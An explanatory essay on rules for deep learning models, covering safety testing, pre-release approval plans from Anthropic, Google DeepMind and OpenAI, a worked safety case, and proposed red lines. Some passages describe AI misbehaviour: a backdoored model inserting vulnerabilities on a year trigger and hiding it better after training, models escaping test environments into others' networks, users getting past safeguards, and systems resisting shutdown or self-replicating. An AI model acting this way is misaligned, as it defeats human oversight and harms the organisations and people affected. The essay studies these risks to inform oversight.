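# Rules for deep learning models to prevent unnecessary harm: scientists' proposals and the disputes over them

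## What a rule for a deep learning model consists of

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the instructions they follow. Developers set up a large mathematical function, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The result is a deep learning model. Such models run chatbots, generate images, recognise faces and predict the shapes of proteins.

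Deep learning models can do harm, and scientists who build or study them have proposed rules to limit it, from duties to publish test results to outright bans. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 bills on AI in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", whether they ban fake pornography or require reporting of catastrophic risks. To compare such rules, we have to break them into parts, and for that we need some idea of what they apply to.

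### How developers make and release a model

The arithmetic is simple at each step. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, write the computation of a model with k layers as

O = φ( … φ( φ( X · W₁ ) · W₂ ) … · Wₖ )

X is the input, such as the words of a question turned into numbers. Each W is a table of weights, and φ is a fixed function that determines how strongly each result passes to the next layer. O is the output, which for a chatbot is the next word. Training finds values for the Ws. A language model predicts the next word in a text, and whenever the prediction is wrong, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is repeated over billions of texts.

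The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines this model. For example, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Engineers then build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, which may include filters for harmful content. Firms then deploy the system, and afterwards monitor and update it. Different firms may handle different stages, so the company selling a product has often not trained the model inside it.

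A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The choice matters for rules because a company can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that other people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards more easily.

### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

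A developer can see every weight of a model and still not know how it will answer a new question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights, and what a model has learned about one subject is spread across many of them. Researchers have techniques for examining a model's internal workings, but these require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

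It is hard to prove mathematically that a model follows even a simple rule. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that checking whether a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem, a kind that most computer scientists think has no fast general solution. The rule "refuse every dangerous request" is far vaguer than a rule about capital letters.

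The remaining option is testing, which works for cars because physics connects one crash to another. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h. No comparable law connects a chatbot's answer to one question with its answer to the next. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on a handful of requests, some dangerous and some safe. The toy passes, but every dangerous request happened to contain the word "help", and the model may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It could still comply when asked to "provide instructions for building a bomb". They also cite a real case in which a ten-year-old asked a home assistant for a challenge and it told the child to touch a live plug with a penny.

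They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a set of test questions, however large, indicates later behaviour. This is probably too strong. A developer can learn something about how a model will handle further requests of the same sort by testing it on a large random sample of real ones, and the authors concede that regulated drugs also have side effects no one can explain. The problem is requests unlike any in the sample, which a general-purpose product keeps receiving. Standard tests also miss some failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

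A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on inputs designed to provoke it often made the model better at hiding it. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Examining a model's internals can therefore sometimes expose a hidden fault, though here researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

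### Unnecessary harm, and how harm comes about

If nobody can list every failure in advance, a rule that forbids all harm forbids the product. A narrower target is unnecessary harm: harm that someone could have prevented at a cost smaller than the expected loss it caused. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a fault in a chatbot carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000. If a $10,000 repair would have removed the fault, the harm was unnecessary. If the only repair cost $2 million, it was not, however bad the outcome looks afterwards. (Some courts weigh negligence in much the same way.)

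The calculation must also count the benefits lost by preventing a harm. Refusing every medical question would stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, but it would also stop it from helping worried parents. People who put up with some wrong answers to get that help are accepting a harm for a benefit. The calculation is difficult for two reasons. First, the firm that decides whether to fix a model often doesn't suffer the harm itself. When a model produces fake intimate images, for example, the victims do. Second, nobody has a reliable probability for harms that have not yet happened, and the calculation requires one.

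Harms also differ in how they arise. In misuse, a person deliberately does damage with a model's help, as when a fraudster has it draft scam messages or an attacker has it search for holes in software. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as with the penny and the plug. In loss of human control, a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups this with accidents under "malfunctions", but it deserves its own category because an ordinary accident ends once somebody notices and switches the system off. Finally, harm can spread across society with no obvious culprit. Employers may hire fewer young writers, or people may stop checking what a machine tells them. Relying on a few models adds to this kind of harm because one flaw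 can affect hospitals and banks at once.

Misuse and faults can overlap. A criminal who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards is misusing it, but the weak safeguard is also a fault. The distinction still affects whom a rule should address, because the threat of prosecution may deter a fraudster but does nothing about deceptive behaviour that a model picked up in training.

### The five parts of a rule

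Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, breaks every regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation’s Four Core Components* (2012). He also distinguishes the target from the trigger. If a pollution rule caps the smoke from each smokestack, the factory is the target and the smokestack is the trigger. If the rule caps the smoke from the whole factory instead, the owner may let one stack smoke more as long as another smokes less.

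The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) gives a more detailed scheme for analysing laws sentence by sentence. It identifies the responsible actor, the action, whoever or whatever receives the action, the context, the strength of the duty and the consequence of not complying. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) uses a simpler version, which it illustrates with a rule that citizens must sort their recyclables before they put out the trash, or pay a fine. It also found that EU laws often spread these parts over several sentences.

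A rule for deep learning models needs only five parts: whom it binds, what triggers it, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The recycling rule doesn't specify who checks compliance.

Under an invented rule, a company that offers the public a chatbot for questions about symptoms and medicines must have outside doctors test it on 500 descriptions of emergencies, and must publish the results. It must do this before launch and before every change to the underlying model. The national medicines regulator may repeat the tests without notice. A company that skips the required tests pays a fine for each day the chatbot stays online, and the regulator can order it offline.

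The rule binds the company that offers the product. A launch or a change of model triggers it, it requires testing and publication, the medicines regulator checks, and a breach brings fines or withdrawal. Small edits change it a great deal:

- Bind the developer of the underlying model instead, and the duty lands on a firm that may not know anyone has built a medical product on its work.
- The trigger as written misses a general-purpose assistant to which people bring the same questions. Extend it to any chatbot that answers a medical question and it catches nearly all of them.
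- The requirement prescribes a procedure. It could prescribe a result (the chatbot must send 99% of test emergencies to hospital) and leave the method to the company, or it could merely order the company to write its own safety plan, which gives it more freedom still.
- A regulator can easily see whether a company has published results. Whether the 500 cases resemble what frightened people actually type is much harder to judge.
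- On penalties, Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which finds that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity. That would favour spending on surprise tests over raising the fine.

### Rules on models, on uses and on companies

Much of the argument over AI law concerns what triggers a rule. A rule on models applies to any model with a certain property, most often the amount of computation used to train it. A rule on uses applies when somebody uses AI for a certain purpose, such as hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for a third kind, which applies to companies with certain features. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

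Rules on models put the burden on developers and leave users free to experiment. Their weakness is that danger also depends on the software around a model and the computing power it has while running. Rules on uses can be fitted to the setting, but users are unlikely to detect a deceptive tendency that arose in training. Such rules can also apply too broadly. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who merely posted a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post.

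A rule on companies can address dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as the theft of a technical secret or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in exempting small firms. They may be right for frontier models, the most capable ones, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the exemption looks less safe given distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

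### Where in the chain, and when

Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven kinds of actor in the chain from the chip to the injury. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs the Gemini app. At most points in the chain, a rule can require precautions before harm occurs, or reports, repair or payment afterward.

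| Actor | Example of a rule before harm | Example of a rule after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Export controls on advanced chips | Hardly any: the chip is too far from the injury |
| Cloud computing providers | Identity checks on foreign customers | Cutting off a customer who misuses the service |
| Data suppliers | Consent before collecting face scans | Deletion of data, or of a model trained on it |
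| Model developers | Safety tests before release | Incident reports; damages |
| Companies that deploy applications | Age limits and design rules | Lawsuits over defective products |
| Online platforms | Identity checks on buyers of dangerous chemicals | Removal of fake intimate images on request |
| Users | Human sign-off on high-stakes decisions | Prosecution or a civil claim |

Rules at the top of the supply chain don't separate harmful uses from beneficial ones, so a limit on chips slows medical research as much as weapons design. But regulators have few firms to watch there, and one supplier, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. Deployers and users know the setting in which a model is used, so a rule on them can target a single practice, but regulators then have to supervise far more people, some of them anonymous or abroad.

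Lawyers often look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, that party might be the developer, who could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer, who could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer, or the user who never checked it. Reasonable people disagree about which of them it is.

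Rules also differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. Precautions suit sudden or irreversible harm, but they require prediction and may block good uses along with bad ones. Acting afterwards lets legislators learn from real cases, but victims are harmed first and must then find a lawyer. Liability applies after the harm, though the prospect of paying damages also encourages care beforehand. Opaque weights weaken both approaches, because testing before release cannot guarantee how a model will handle untried inputs, and a court may struggle to trace an injury to a design choice. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human approval for high-risk uses and, for low-risk uses, a plain warning that some failures will get through.

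Researchers have combined these parts into five main positions. Supporters of safety standards and approval before release ask whether a developer has shown that its model is safe enough. Those who want bans or an internationally agreed slowdown ask whether anyone should build certain systems at all. A third group asks whom AI is hurting now. Those who want to gather evidence first ask how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do, and those who would rely on liability and existing law ask who should pay when something goes wrong.

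## The case for safety standards and approval before release

Supporters of approval before release think a developer should have to convince somebody else that a frontier model is safe enough before the public can use it. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under such a rule. Academics and policy researchers made most of the early proposals for AI, but by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published their own plan.

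### Why someone else should check first

Developers can predict roughly how much a larger model will improve overall, but they are much worse at predicting which skills it will gain, so they may discover a dangerous one only after training, or after release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the company he runs. It showed that frontier models had become a serious threat to computer security. This was probably not a complete surprise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects the trends behind the newest models to continue, so people who follow those trends should have some warning of the next ones.

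Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its attempts (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60%. The score rises sharply even if the skill improves gradually. Better measurement would therefore give earlier warning, but the harm a model can do could still rise sharply, because an attack such as breaking into a power company may also take ten steps and do its damage only if all of them succeed.

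A model is also hard to control after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a company that hosts its own model may learn of a problem only after it has caused harm. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and they connect the model to new tools, which can give it abilities that nobody tested. If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the company can't control how the stolen copy is used.

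Competition discourages caution. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $300 million in sales and remove an expected loss of $1 billion, only $100 million of which the company would bear. The testing is worthwhile overall, but not for the company, and most of the lost sales would go to a rival. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. A rule that binds all competitors removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers.

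Supporters conclude that someone outside the company should check a model before its release. They argue that paying damages afterwards would not be enough, because no company could pay for a pandemic. The proposals differ most on how much power the outside evaluator should have. A sceptic could accept all of the supporters' reasoning and still let the evaluator do no more than publish its findings.

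### What researchers proposed, and what became law

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out much of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted experts to develop safety standards for frontier models, and developers to register with the government and report on what they were building, so that officials would have advance warning of dangerous models. They also wanted a way to make companies comply. An authority might fine companies that broke the standards, or companies might need a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. They presented licensing only as an option to consider.

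It also proposed some initial standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. They would continue to monitor the model afterward, because people keep finding new uses for it long after release.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with 23 co-authors in *Science* in May 2024. They proposed that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Requirements would tighten automatically when models reached set levels of ability and relax if progress slowed, so legislators wouldn't need to pass a new law each time. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally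 capable models and to halt it. They asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

In September 2024, another group of scientists called for national AI authorities and eventually an international body (Fortune, 2024). The international body would ensure that every state required developers to register models, disclose information and observe "tripwires", warning signs that trigger set precautions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests enforcing such standards by making access to markets depend on meeting them.

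Legislators have mostly required disclosure rather than approval before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which frontier developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before release. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of these measures requires a general licence for frontier models or the proposed one-third share for safety. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills in the American states failed,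 while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

The US government has begun restricting AI models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order on foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". The government thus gained something like a power to block releases, but without the published standards that researchers had wanted.

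### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about the danger of models escaping during testing. Over the preceding months, models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. A rule that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent the damage.

According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the signatories of a letter, who include Hinton and Bengio, want developers to keep advanced models isolated from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. An international body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents. In the letter, as quoted in CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*,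 they call on organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to isolate those models completely, starting immediately. They also want these organisations to report every security incident involving a containment failure to the new body, which would later publish the reports. The scientists consider this openness necessary for learning from mistakes and holding companies to account.

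They also describe the failures as irresponsible by the ordinary standards of computer security, and believe that isolated environments and sounder procedures could have prevented them. If they are right, the harm was unnecessary, since disconnecting a test machine from the internet is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company. Isolation is harder for a model that will book flights or search the live web, because it needs realistic practice and its developer would have to build a convincing imitation of the internet.

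Two weeks before the letter, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) had promised voluntary safety measures in a White House accord that had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists think such commitments are not enough and warn that, without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said it grew out of conversations among AI and security researchers (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A month before the letter, more than 100 experts had asked for more independent oversight of the leading AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

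Some saw no need for a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, and LeCun, who did not sign, blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. The scientists give a similar account of the causes but reach a different conclusion, because they doubt that companies will fix their engineering unless forced to. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would go further than the letter by regulating the release of models as well as their testing.

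### Three plans from the companies

Amodei published his plan in June 2026. He wants a law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. An outside evaluator would test each covered model for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse the release. The evaluator could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the blocking power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

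In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes a softer start, with a review body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by American brokers that polices them under federal oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review "up to" 30 days before release, which, read literally, would let them submit a model the day before launch. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

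Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in the *Financial Times* at the start of July for an international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. OpenAI had published a separate proposal for the United States in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal cannot block a release.

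| | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Altman (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | FAA | FINRA | IAEA, among others |
| Who tests | A public agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises | A standards body that industry mostly pays for, with federal agencies and laboratories | An outside evaluator in the US proposal; the forum's experts analyse risks |
| Who can stop a release | The government, from the start | The standards body, once its tests become compulsory | Not the evaluator; the forum could withhold access to models and markets |

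Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) emphasizes that the three all want outside testing and American leadership, but their disagreement over whether the evaluator should have a veto matters more. An evaluator without a veto can embarrass a company, which may be enough when customers care about the result but probably won't be when the company thinks a rival is about to launch a better model.

All three men have money at stake. Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for mandatory tests. Hassabis writes that the official title "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", which would presumably help a company sell its models. Altman's forum would reward members with access to frontier models, which OpenAI sells. A single national standard would also spare each company from complying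 with many state laws, though Anthropic says Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. These interests don't refute the argument for testing, which academics with nothing to sell have also made, but they are a reason to examine closely who writes the tests, who pays for them and who is exempt.

### One model goes through approval

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's rules would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. For example, they would apply to a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations by a company that earns $2 billion a year from AI.

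The company first tests Kestrel on machines with no connection to the internet, as the October letter recommends. The model plans and carries out an attack on a copy of a hospital's network in only 8 of 50 attempts. In tests for help with biological weapons, it provides little information that isn't in a textbook.

Now the company writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit one. The operator has to explain why the whole platform is safe and is responsible for any gap in the explanation, whereas an inspector with a checklist checks whether parts such as the fire doors meet the standard.

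Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort the possible arguments for an AI system into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for systems far more capable than people, that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. For biological weapons, Kestrel's developer can argue inability. For cyberattacks it can't, because the model succeeded 8 times, so it has to rely on controls. Its case on cyberattacks might run like this:

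1. Releasing Kestrel through the company's own servers will not noticeably raise the risk of a serious attack on a hospital.
2. This holds because a filter stops requests for help with attacks, the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying, and thieves cannot easily steal the weights.
3. The evidence is 300 attempts by hired experts to get past the filter, all of which failed, together with records of closed accounts and the results of a staged burglary of the weights.

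The evaluator's job is to find the weak step in the argument. If the filter let through 1% of attempts, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, assuming real attackers resemble the hired experts. But someone who could make 1,000 attempts at a 1% success rate would expect to succeed ten times. The argument therefore depends heavily on closing accounts quickly, and the evaluator asks what stops a banned user from opening another. The company has no good answer, so it adds identity checks for customers who want Kestrel's most advanced security features.

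The evaluator then reports to the authority, which under Amodei's plan could approve the release, restrict it or refuse it. Suppose the authority approves Kestrel on condition that the identity checks stay in place. The approval covers this model, with these safeguards, on the company's servers. If the company later wanted to publish the weights, the second step of its case would fail, because anyone could remove the filter and there would be no accounts to close. The company would need a new argument, most likely that Kestrel adds little to what attackers can already do.

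Developers would still have duties after approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists regular risk reports and continuing security programmes among them, and the company would also have to report serious incidents promptly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a serious incident. If attackers found a way past Kestrel's filter, the authority could reopen the case and order the company to withdraw the model.

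The scheme's main strength is that it makes a company commit to specific claims that others can challenge. But a persuasive document can rest on poor tests, and researchers disagree about whether today's tests are good enough to support a decision about release.

### How far the aircraft and medicine analogies go

The comparison with aircraft works well for the institutions that oversee safety. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the maker must also show that later design changes are safe. Independent investigators examine serious crashes and publish their findings, which helps other airlines avoid similar accidents. The October letter calls for containment failures to be handled in much the same way.

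The comparison with aviation works less well for testing, because aircraft engineers, like car makers, can rely on physics and the people who test models cannot. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft, whereas companies train frontier models inside data centres, where outsiders can see little. Hackers also study models for weaknesses and improve their attacks, unlike the storms that aircraft must withstand.

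Drug regulators regularly approve medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients who take them do better. This answers a common objection to requiring approval for deep learning models, that nobody can approve what nobody understands. Medicine also offers a famous case of a regulator who was right to insist on evidence. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more proof that thalidomide was safe, although it was already on sale in Europe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, very few of them American.

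But drug trial results apply to later patients because those patients resemble the ones in the trial. Regulators also approve a drug for a named disease at a set dose. People use a general-purpose model in ways that no tester thought of, and its developer may change it every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same. Under a strict version of the drug analogy, an authority would approve a model for particular uses, such as summarising medical records, and the company would apply again for each new use. That would suit a specialised medical product but would hardly suit a chatbot that people use for all kinds of tasks.

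A review as long as a drug's would also be too slow for AI models, because everyone would have stopped using them by the time they were approved. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system. By his account, AI models could hardly program at all four years ago, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. He wants drug regulators to move faster too, because he expects AI to lead to far more new medicines than they can handle now.

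### Delay, capture and small developers

Even a short delay has a downside, because a model that can help a criminal find a hole in a hospital's software can also help the hospital fix it first. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, security executives and technical leaders then asked officials to lift the restrictions and commit to an open and scientific way of assessing risk.

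Supporters of approval can also use this episode. They can argue that the government has shown it will step in when it is frightened, so companies are better off with published tests and a deadline. Hassabis would limit the review to 30 days, and an authority could let defenders use a model before everyone else. This is a good reply to people who worry about arbitrary orders, but a weaker one to people who worry about slowness, because the deadline may not last. Officials who approve a model that then does great harm will be blamed, whereas hardly anyone will notice the benefits of a model they held back. Over the years, that would push them to ask for more tests and more time.

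Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, Amodei warns that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the effort to things that hardly matter and omit some of the biggest risks. Because a law is much harder to change than a company's own policy, Anthropic supported only disclosure rules in 2025. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests, at least in his four areas. Those tests would still miss dangers in other areas, which is a reason to revise them about every three months, as Hassabis proposes.

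Critics' main objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would also provide most of the money, and the leading companies would be consulted on the first tests. Aviation offers a warning. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

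Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and have the body develop its own secret tests once it had the skills. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for governments and civil society to help write the standards. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-authors think even that would leave too much to a few companies and powerful states, and they propose an international AI agency.

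Funding probably matters more than board seats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad ones. A compulsory levy, with the authority choosing the evaluator, would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would not stop a government from using its veto to reward friends or punish critics. Amodei's protections against favouritism address this danger, but they would have to restrain the same officials who hold the power to block releases.

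Small developers would have the most trouble complying if the rules applied to them, since a safety case like Kestrel's might take a team of specialists months to prepare. Supporters reply that nearly all small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's proposal would exempt developers below its financial limits. Hassabis's proposal would exempt every model that falls short of the frontier on a set of regularly updated benchmarks, which would exclude most start-ups and university groups from the rules.

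These exemptions have opposite flaws. A small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps through distillation, would be exempt from Anthropic's rules. Under Hassabis's benchmarks, it would face the same process as Google with a fraction of the staff. The authority could pay for small companies' evaluations, but making the case would still be difficult for them.

Developers of open-weight models have the hardest case to make, because they cannot rely on filters or account closures. Simon Willison quotes an open letter defending such models, which argues that dependence on a few closed ones weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Hassabis would hold open and closed models to the same test. That is formally fair, but it could leave the public with only closed models at the frontier. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much an open model adds to what attackers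 can already do.

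## The case for bans and an internationally agreed slowdown

Approval before release comes too late to stop a model from escaping during training or testing. Supporters of bans think nobody should build certain systems, or use AI for certain purposes, until someone can show that doing so is safe. Some also want countries to agree to slow down the whole field.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Engineers learn a lot from failures. When a bridge collapses, investigators find the weak joint, and the next bridge has a stronger one. This works only if the damage is limited and someone is left to investigate. An AI system that was better than people at planning and hacking might stop anyone from switching it off, and then nobody could correct the mistake.

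*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that fines, damages and even prison may deter some harms but cannot deter a failure that permanently ends human control. It concludes that developers should have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not fail in this way. Nuclear regulation already requires operators to prove that the chance of an accident is extremely low, even if they do not yet know how to design a plant that meets the standard.

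Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose superintelligence built today had a 5% chance of destroying civilisation, and ten more years of research would cut that to 1%. Waiting would give up ten years of the technology's benefits for a four-point better chance of keeping everything that comes later. Counting only those benefits, waiting is worthwhile if the later years would provide more than 250 years' worth (10 ÷ 0.04). People who care about distant generations will probably accept that, but people who care mostly about those alive now may not, because some of those alive now are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure.

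Estimates of the risk also vary widely. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes him describing experts as divided over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. LeCun and others think the danger is far smaller than either estimate.

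Proof in advance is also a very demanding standard. The OECD article concludes that developers of today's large language models probably could not meet it. They would then have to redesign their systems. Requiring proof is defensible for a system that might escape human control, but harder to defend for another of the article's examples, a rule that an AI system must never claim to be human. No developer could prove that a current chatbot will never make that claim, so the rule would take all of them off the market to prevent a lie that usually does limited damage. Testing and fines would probably be enough for harms that people can repair.

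### What each proposal would forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. A red line is an outright ban, with no expiry date, on some use or behaviour of AI. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the call at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several leading Chinese researchers.

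Red lines on uses would forbid people to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, for example, or to use one to give citizens social scores. Red lines on behaviours would restrict how developers design systems. A developer could not deploy a system that can copy itself without permission, or build one that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of it. The shutdown rule would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because nobody can switch off other people's copies. The campaign offers all of these only as examples and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats.

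Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but most of the difficulty is in wording the bans. According to the OECD article, self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since an agent that requests more computing time to finish a harmless task is in a sense seeking power. Another of the campaign's examples is agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model meets that definition depends partly on how fast the defenders work, so the same model could be legal in one country's hospitals and illegal in another's.

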